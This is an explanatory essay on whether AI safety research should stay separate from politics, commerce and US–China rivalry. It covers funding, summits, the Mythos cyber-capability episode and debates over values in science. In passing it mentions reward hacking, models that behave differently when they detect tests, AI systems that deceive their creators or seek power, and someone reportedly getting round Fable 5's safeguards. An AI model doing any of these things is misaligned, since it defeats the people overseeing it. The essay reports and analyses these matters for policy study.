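# Whether AI safety should be kept separate from politics and commerce

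## What "keeping AI safety separate" can mean

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially the most capable ones. These harms include misuse, such as a model helping someone break into a hospital's computers, and models pursuing goals their makers never intended. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the technical side of the field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems for engineers. One was reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Another was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that is too hard or too plentiful for them to check. Researchers have since added interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), AI control (limiting the damage a model could do if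 its goals turned out bad) and tests for dangerous abilities.

AI ethics is research on present harms of AI, such as bias, unfairness and lack of accountability, and its authors and venues are largely separate from those of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. However, they sorted the papers by keyword, and by that measure about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields, so the two are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests. Some ethics researchers object that worry about future catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers answer that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes in a model.

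Four kinds of organisation do safety research: universities, non-profits, state institutes and frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Philanthropy pays for much of the work outside the companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, puts Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) far ahead of other donors, with $409 million in 2025 and about $1 billion expected for 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The next largest figure for 2026 is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

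Government funding has grown as well. The claim in *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built from 323 dated events, that it overtook philanthropy around 2023 looks doubtful, because the history counts only the grants its author could itemise. These total about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, and Coefficient alone gave more than that in 2025, according to Manifund's figures. Neither count includes what frontier companies spend on their own safety teams. A researcher with a grant from a state institute may also be spending company money, since the UK's AI Security Institute has a pooled research fund of over £27 million, and Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers.

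### How the interests became attached

Before 2020 the AI safety field was small enough for one donor to shape it, and its ties to what are now frontier companies are about as old as its large-scale funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists only five events between 2005 and 2012, all foundings of organisations, including the company DeepMind. Open Philanthropy entered the field after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Its spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million that year to $43.2 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

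OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI a matter for heads of government. In November 2023 the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks. On the second day a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, not including China, along with the EU and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

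The next summit, in South Korea, kept the focus on safety, but by mid-2024 people had begun to use "AI safety" to mean different things. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described how Elon Musk and his allies had started using the phrase to mean removing limits on what a chatbot may say, limits they regarded as censorship. Others still used it to mean preventing catastrophe, or preventing biased and false answers.

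The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago", but to talk about AI opportunity. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already ahead and paralyse a promising technology, and said he wanted American AI to remain the world's standard. Deseret News (2025) reported that he then declined to sign the summit's final statement. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech as a much-needed change of direction.

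In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests the turn may be due to new governments, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. The British and American safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names the same year. The 2026 meeting in the series was the India AI Impact Summit, and by the US midterm elections that November, AI had become a campaign issue.

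### Four separations

Someone who says that AI safety should stay out of politics and commerce may have any of four things in mind.

In the narrowest sense, keeping AI safety separate means that a document reports findings and leaves recommendations to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) follows this rule. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. The rule does not restrict contributors' other work. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, also founded LawZero, a safety non-profit.

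Separating research from company money concerns who pays and employs the researchers, regardless of what they write. The Astralis Foundation, a British funder, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Separation is harder for Coefficient Giving because it sometimes invests in for-profit AI companies. According to Manifund, it gives the shares to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial stake in the outcome when it makes grants for AI policy.

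Keeping the movement separate from political parties means not allying with any of them. "The movement" usually means the donors, campaigners and think tanks around the research as well as the researchers. They can press for a law without joining a party's coalition, and they can look for common ground with whoever is in power. Whittlestone advises roughly the latter, suggesting proposals that reduce risk and also serve a government's other aims, such as preparing for cyberattacks on power grids. She adds that the other aim must be real, because she thinks it wrong to introduce safety measures under false pretences.

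Keeping AI safety separate can also mean separating it from rivalry between states. On this view, a dangerous model is a danger to everyone, and research on it should not become a way for one country to stay ahead of another. The Bletchley Declaration comes close to this view when it describes many of the risks as "inherently international in nature".

In practice, people and institutions can easily keep one kind of separation without the others. At the two-day Bletchley summit, governments put safety ahead of rivalry by inviting China to sign the declaration, but they also included frontier companies in the talks. Astralis refuses money from frontier companies and from governments and parties active in AI policy, and it funds safety cooperation in Asia, including China. Yet it also funds AI governance work, so it does not object to moving from findings to policy. A scientist at a frontier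 company can publish test results without recommendations, while a professor who has never taken a company's money can campaign for a candidate. Saying that one is "for" or "against" separation therefore means little without specifying which kind.

### One finding, four uses

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Within ten weeks that finding had served four different purposes.

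It was first a research result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes the method. The researchers put a program's source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a security flaw. Working on its own, the model read the code, ran the program, tested its guesses and wrote a bug report that demonstrated the attack. It found thousands of serious flaws this way. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the findings by hand and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had. Individual findings like these are easy to check, whoever paid for the research, because a tester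 can see whether the machine crashes.

The finding then became a reason for regulation. Companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and Lawfare reports that Trump administration officials then showed interest in clamping down. According to the advocacy group Encode AI, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested in May that future models able to create such vulnerabilities should reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order that President Trump issued on 2 June was milder. It lets developers of very capable models volunteer for a 30-day government review before release, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Mythos was not the only cause of this activity. One source told Axios (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026) that a related plan, for the Pentagon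 to lead safety testing of AI that public bodies use, was being prepared before the model came out.

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), was also an advertisement. It describes the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg alongside a list of partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the model's top scores on coding tests, and its price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The company probably could not have avoided this altogether, because it attributes the hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so any warning about that ability also promotes the model. Anthropic did hold the model back from general sale and promise up to $100 million in free use for people defending software, neither of which is a normal way to promote a product. Some observers were unmoved. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI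 models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who remarked that a company which describes its product "as a munition in every press release" will find a government that believes it.

He said so because of the fourth use. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model built on Mythos with safeguards to block the hacking abilities. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which legally limit foreigners' access to technology, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a newer Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few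 minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. After stressing the extent of its model's abilities in April, the company had reason in June to stress how ordinary this demonstration was. Both statements can be true, but outsiders who cannot test the models will notice that each suited the company when it was made.

The government had interests of its own. It had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and some of the people Kahn cites saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.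 Safety researchers normally use that word to mean that a model does what people intend.

Every one of these uses except the first depends on a premise that the finding does not supply. Someone arguing for mandatory testing must believe that attackers will gain more from such models than defenders, or at least gain sooner, and that companies left alone would test too little. Someone arguing for shutting out foreigners must also believe that foreigners are more likely to attack and cannot get equivalent models elsewhere, though Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. A customer deciding whether to buy the model only has to believe that it is worth the price.

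The four separations lead to different objections to the story, but none of them gives grounds to doubt that the flaw in OpenBSD is real. Someone who wants findings kept apart from recommendations, or safety apart from national rivalry, can object to the April announcement's claim that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Someone worried about company money will ask why the seller ran the test. Someone who wants safety kept out of party politics will be concerned about the administration's feud with the company.

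### Four positions and four questions of fact

People tend to take one of four positions on this question. Some treat AI safety as a shared scientific problem and want people of any party, company or country to be able to use its findings, so they defend most of the separations. Others think the research cannot be neutral, because judging which harms count, or how much evidence is enough, already involves values and interests. A third group takes a position between these two and would enter politics only as far as safety requires. They would campaign for a testing law, for example, but not for a party's other causes. A fourth group works for safety inside competing frontier companies because they believe that whoever builds the most capable systems has the most say in how safe they are, though critics suspect them of self-interest.

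Part of this disagreement is about values, and evidence will not settle it. A good deal of it, however, depends on four questions of fact:

- Do company money and employment distort safety findings? If they do not, there is much less reason to keep researchers off company payrolls.
- Does linking safety to rivalry with China help or hinder it? The link might win government attention and funds, or it might speed up the race and close off cooperation.
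- What have party politics and political alliances gained for AI safety, and what have they cost it?
- Do advocacy and visible self-interest cost researchers the public's trust?

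## The case for treating AI safety as a shared scientific problem

People who defend most of the separations usually start from the kind of harm they want to prevent. Governments and companies guard research that gives them an advantage, often with good reason. But if a model slipped out of its operators' control in one country, it could damage banks and power grids in others, so even bitter rivals have some reason to want each other's safeguards to work. The argument has four steps:

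1. Loss of control over an AI system, or mass misuse of one, would harm every side.
2. Whether a safeguard works does not depend on who is asking.
3. Rivals will accept a safety finding only if its source is not a party to their rivalry.
4. Researchers should therefore do safety work, and report it, apart from that rivalry.

Most people who argue this way have the United States and China in mind, but the same reasoning applies to companies and political parties.

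The US and Chinese governments both say they share some of the danger from AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the American non-profit MIRI, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". That September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to continue their talks and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The claim that both countries face the same harm is most convincing for accidents and for attacks by criminals, whom neither government controls. It is weaker for misuse by states, because a model that can break into computers is an asset to the government that owns it, and that government may not want a rival to learn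 how to defend against it.

The claim that a safeguard works or fails regardless of who asks applies an old idea about science. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term universalism for the principle that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality or creed of the person making it. If a researcher can trick a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the same trick works in Beijing and in Boston. Ideas about safety also seem to spread across borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites China's AI Safety and Development Association as evidence that they can spread between political systems without a treaty.

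However, people must first agree on what a safeguard is for. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments do. Someone who judges safeguards by their effect on social stability might consider a filter that suppresses criticism of a government a success, while someone with a different standard would consider it harmful.

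The strongest reason for separation is the need for a neutral source of safety findings. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) describes the problem from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models looks inseparable from those companies' interests. A safety pledge that no outsider has checked offers little reassurance in Washington, even if it is sincere. Rivals can sometimes check a finding themselves instead of trusting its source, as with the flaw in OpenBSD. Neutrality matters more when outsiders cannot repeat the test, such as when a developer states that its unreleased model resists misuse.

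### The value-free ideal and the honest broker

This argument rests on what philosophers call the value-free ideal, the principle that moral, political and commercial values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. The ideal still lets scientists use such values to decide what to study, which experiments are ethical and what to do with the results. For example, a team may study biological weapons and withhold dangerous details because it fears an attack, but that fear should not change its estimate of how much an AI model would help a novice build such a weapon.

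In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way of keeping to the ideal even when a decision is urgent. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether that is probable enough to act on. Critics doubt that scientists can avoid weighing the consequences of error themselves. If they can, a regulator, a company and a foreign government can all use the same AI safety test result without accepting one another's aims, because the result contains no judgment about whether regulation or American leadership is desirable.

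A scientist who judges evidence impartially still has to decide how to give advice. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke illustrates the choice with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. An issue advocate argues for one restaurant, while an honest broker offers a guide to all the restaurants in town so that the visitor can choose by taste and budget. In policy, an issue advocate tries to narrow the options to one, while an honest broker widens the range or at least makes it clearer. Pielke thinks that committees with varied views are usually better honest brokers than individuals. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as though the science required it, but not to open advocacy.

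Pielke also separates problems by how far people share aims. When a tornado approaches, everyone in the building wants to survive, and information about its path nearly settles what to do. More information would not settle a dispute over abortion, because people disagree about values. Those who argue for a shared science treat loss of control like the tornado. The comparison fits the aim of avoiding a catastrophe, which hardly anyone opposes, but not the choice between releasing a powerful model now and waiting a year, because people differ over how likely the catastrophe is and how much the benefits of AI are worth. On such questions, Pielke would have advisers set out several policies or argue openly for one, so under his account scientists need not stay silent about policy.

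### Dialogues, a research agenda and a report

Chatham House argues that meetings between scientists can take some of the politics out of international talks on safety, partly because scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than political leaders are. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Tsinghua computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the best-known of these meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in October 2023. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. He credits those conferences with influencing several arms-control treaties.

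At each dialogue, scientists and governance experts spend a few days drafting a joint statement, and at several they have also met officials. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, participants in Beijing in March 2024 proposed "red lines" for developers. These would rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. That September in Venice, they asked states to make AI safety an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). A 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception by AI systems. At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, participants warned that groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level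 cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

In Pielke's terms, these scientists are issue advocates. They try to keep safety apart from national rivalry, but they freely recommend policies. The Venice statement, for example, calls on states to require independent audits of models before release. The dialogues also have commercial ties. Gardels wants "disinterested scientists" to counterbalance people who develop AI for power or profit, yet the Venice signatories included a researcher at Anthropic and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. "Disinterested" is therefore a poor description of the group, though the presence of these two signatories may have made the proposals more realistic.

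IDAIS reports that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the Beijing red lines. The US and Chinese governments have been slower to reach a formal agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit without an agreement on AI, though US officials had announced plans for a line for reporting incidents.

Singapore's government has sponsored a narrower agreement, a list of shared research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there in April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combines existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's safety institute, and was revised over several rounds of comments until it contained "points of broad consensus". That method makes the list easy to accept but tends to leave out whatever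 the participants disagreed about.

A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues. Contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Among the priorities are tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards that still work after people retrain a downloaded model. The document covers only technical research and is labeled "not a policy document". Even so, its summary argues that better methods will not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers. That is a view about policy, though few people would call it partisan, and developers who oppose regulation could reasonably object to it.

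The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps more strictly to findings. Governments nominate a panel that gives only technical feedback. Bengio leads a separate team of more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and non-profits, who have full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept. Governments have less control over this report than over those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summary for policymakers they approve line by line. The report is not fully separate from government or industry, since the UK's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI review a draft.

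The ban on recommendations makes it easier for nominees of China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the European Union to work together, because they can all comment on whether a test is reliable but would struggle to agree on how to regulate AI. The report is meant to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The 2026 edition has a narrower remit than its predecessor. It deals with "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to others, such as the United Nations' new scientific panel. The value-free ideal permits this choice because it affects which topics are covered, not how evidence is weighed. Still, readers who care most about present harms will find less in the report than they did a year earlier.

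This neutrality has not kept both China and the United States involved. The 29 countries that nominated panel members in 2026 include China but not the United States, which had taken part in earlier editions, although American academics and companies still contributed. By then the phrase "AI safety" had become suspect in Washington, and careful procedure will do little to persuade a government that objects to the subject. In March 2025 the US standards agency told its partner scientists to remove the phrase from the skills expected of members, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*.

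The dialogues, the Singapore list and the report also draw on many of the same people. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the Singapore steering committee, and Russell, Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the report that Bengio chairs. Agreement among the three projects is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than agreement among separate groups would be.

### Which research rivals could share

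Some safety research would be useful to an enemy, so a general call for cooperation does not settle what to cooperate on. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four areas of work and asked the same questions about each:

- Would joint work advance the most powerful AI capabilities worldwide?
- Would it help a rival catch up or pull ahead?
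- Would it expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as a country's digital infrastructure?
- Would it give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

The worry about capabilities has a well-known precedent in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This method made models safer and more useful at the same time.

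The authors found verification to be one of the two areas more suitable for cooperation. It means checking a claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model or whether the developer used a particular dataset. Confirming such a claim usually teaches a rival little about how to build a better model. The authors compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a country that helped to design the checking method might build in a way to cheat. The authors suggest developing such methods in the open and paying people to find flaws. Many of the methods are also immature, so cooperation would involve developing new tools as well as sharing existing ones.

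They also favoured work on protocols, or agreed procedures and standards. Rivals could agree, for instance, on what counts as an AI incident or what a developer's safety plan should contain. Most of this work involves writing down what all parties already know, so it gives away few secrets. But states and companies have often used international standards to promote their own interests, and a process that becomes too politicised may lose scientific rigour.

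Bucknall and colleagues judged shared infrastructure harder to cooperate on. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with it. Software for running tests is less of a problem, and the UK institute already shares its own for free.

Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are difficult for a different reason. Testers looking for the worst a model can do need techniques that draw out its full ability, and although testing alone does not improve a model, a developer can use the same techniques to make a product better. For example, prompting models to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their systems. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Joint tests of the hacking skills that Anthropic reported in Mythos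 would raise these problems, and might also require partners to reveal what they know about attacking computers. Tests for bias or false statements would raise far fewer of these problems.

The 2026 Singapore document cites this paper in support of sharing "risk evaluations", which is more optimistic than the paper is, though Bengio co-wrote both. The two can be reconciled if rivals share methods for making tests reliable but keep the most sensitive tests to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation on evaluations, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating in any area. Their ranking reflects reasoned judgments about risk, so cooperation might still be most worthwhile in an area that is harder to share.

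Rival countries can cooperate on safety. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, since an accident on either side could have started a war. In AI safety research, Americans have co-authored papers with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign authors.

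### Safety as a global public good

The Venice statement called AI safety a "global public good", a term from economics that offers a second argument for sharing it. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, contrasts such goods with ocean fish, which anyone can catch but which run out, and with satellite networks, which many people can use at once but whose owners can keep people out. A stable climate is a public good, and the paper, whose contributors include scholars from Oxford and Tsinghua, suggests that protection from the harms of advanced AI may be another.

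Markets tend to supply too little AI safety work. A company that delays a product to test it pays the whole cost, while people who never buy the product share the benefit. Governments are also tempted to let others pay. This is an argument for public or pooled funding. Scientists who met in Venice proposed international research funds that would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

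"Safety" here can mean either the absence of a global catastrophe or the knowledge of how to prevent one. Only the first is automatically a public good, since no country could keep it to itself. A frontier company can keep a safety method secret, much as the owner of a satellite network can shut others out. The economic argument therefore supports publishing safety methods but does not show that they are already common property. Some safety measures also make models more capable, so sharing them can spread abilities with military uses, as Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge.

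The argument also doesn't strictly depend on cooperation. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a powerful state may gain so much from a public good that it provides the good alone. The United States or China could fund safety research for purely selfish reasons, even during a race, and everyone else would still benefit from what it published. They add that uncoordinated efforts by great powers might make the race worse, which would cancel some of the gain.

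### Chinese versions of the argument

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who has taken part in IDAIS, considers rivalry a danger in itself. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, but that if the two countries used AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She therefore lists geopolitical interference as a third level of concern, alongside the risks of using today's AI and those of future systems.

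Fu's essay also takes a side, blaming the poor atmosphere on American efforts to block China's technological progress. She says that releasing models openly, as most Chinese companies do, fits a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people. Bengio, who was on a panel with her in Paris, worried that bad actors could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness makes problems easier to find. An American official could read the essay as a request to lift restrictions on Chinese companies. Fu may be right that the restrictions harm cooperation, but a call to keep politics out of safety is not neutral when one side would gain more from it.

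Dong shares some of this suspicion, arguing that American safety terms have become tools of industrial policy that give export controls "a respectable name". But Dong does not ask rivals to trust each other first. The Cold War superpowers relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections because they did not trust each other, and Dong proposes an equivalent for AI. Third parties would run repeatable tests for dangerous abilities before release, and systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Rivals would then have less need for a neutral source, because even a partisan one would find it hard to cheat.

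The records and proofs are among the easier things to share by the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues, while tests of a model's ability to write attack code are among the hardest. Dong also concedes that expecting verification to remove politics completely would be "naive". People will still argue about where to draw red lines, where test data should come from and which abilities developers should restrain. Models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so a single certificate would not be enough. Dong wants continuous, independent and jointly designed checks, so the rivals would have to negotiate some of those political questions before anyone could run a test.

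## The case that AI safety research cannot be neutral

Pielke's honest broker presents findings and lets other people choose what to do with them. Critics reply that the findings already contain value judgments. Philosophers of science argue that because any conclusion could be wrong, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. Scholars of technology and society focus on power, since somebody has also decided which harms count as safety problems.

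### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. An inspector should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

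Suppose, for example, that an AI model might cause a harm costing 1,000, and that a precaution costing 10, such as a month of extra testing, would prevent it. The expected harm is 1,000 multiplied by its probability, so the precaution is worth taking if the probability exceeds 10/1,000, or 1%. Now suppose the developer pays the full cost of the precaution but would bear only 5% of the harm, or 50, with the rest falling on other people. For the developer, the precaution is worth taking only if the probability exceeds 10/50, or 20%.

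If the best estimate is 5%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 50 for society and 2.5 for the company. Society should therefore take the precaution, but a company that counts only its own costs should not, even though both have read the evidence correctly.

| Who decides | Cost of precaution to them | Cost of harm to them | They act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
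| A company that bears 5% of the harm | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| A company liable for half of the harm | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| An official who answers for the whole harm but a tenth of the cost of delay | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last row covers the opposite case, in which people act too early because they would be blamed for a disaster but not for the benefits lost through delay. The calculations assume that the precaution removes the danger completely. If it only halved the danger, every threshold would double.

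Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that the stakes determine when to act, but argued that scientists should report only the probability. His example was a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor who might give it to a child needs more confidence in it than a vet who might give it to a pet monkey, so a scientist who declares the batch good or bad once and for all will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to every use would be too strict for the less demanding ones. An AI tester who followed Jeffrey's advice would report the 5% and leave the company and the public to apply their own thresholds.

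Rudner had foreseen this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must still decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. The objection seems less serious in practice, since reporting 5% when the right figure was 6% will rarely change what anyone does.

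In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) gave Jeffrey a better answer, arguing that values enter research before there is any probability to report. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times, first for the original study, then for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote.

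A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless may leave the public exposed to a dangerous chemical, but classing them all as cancer may cause needless regulation. Hiding which slides came from dosed animals, the usual protection against bias, could not fully work here because the rats on higher doses had visibly damaged livers. The tumour count that regulators get from the study already includes these judgments, so they cannot apply their own values to the borderline cases. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

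Testers of AI models face similar choices. They have to decide whether a partly correct answer to a question about making a nerve agent counts as dangerous, and how many questions to ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test with 520 prompts. If the prompts are independent, a model that answers 1% of them harmfully has about a 0.5% chance of passing without a single harmful answer, and a model that answers 0.1% of them harmfully has about a 59% chance. Catching the second model takes a longer test, which is worth running if the harmful answer is a working recipe for a weapon, but probably not if it is an insult. Regulators have begun to use such tests as their main evidence. The paper compares this to early drug approvals, when officials took a lack of side effects in small trials as a sign of safety until disasters such as thalidomide.

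*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. When a result is ambiguous, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a disagreement about this. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and so recommends tests clear enough to persuade the public that a pause is justified. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe, as is common in other high-risk industries. An inconclusive test would allow a release under Righetti's assumption but block it under Miotti and Wasil's proposal.

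Defenders of the value-free ideal can still advise scientists to hedge by giving ranges and stating which assumptions a result depends on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has detailed guidance on doing this. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the panel has to translate its claims for the people who use them. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can resolve all the trade-offs in research. A vaguer statement, for example, is less likely to be wrong but also less useful. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because they must put their results in a form officials can use.

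Hedging therefore reduces the influence of values but does not remove it. Much of Jeffrey's advice is still useful. Testers can publish the borderline answers and report the totals under both a strict and a lenient rule, so readers can see how much the choice of rule matters. Rudner would probably have approved, since he thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgments.

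Douglas also set limits to her argument. Values have little role where there is hardly any doubt, as with the OpenBSD flaw, and none where a mistake would affect nobody outside the field. They may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it. Her argument therefore doesn't justify a company ignoring bad results because they would hurt sales. However, a company could weigh the evidence honestly and still apply its own 20% threshold when it announces that a model is safe, and outsiders might never learn what threshold it used.

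### Who decides what counts as safety

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products. They argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) explains the term: how safe a technology is in use depends on its design and also on the organisations, workers, customs and power relations around it.

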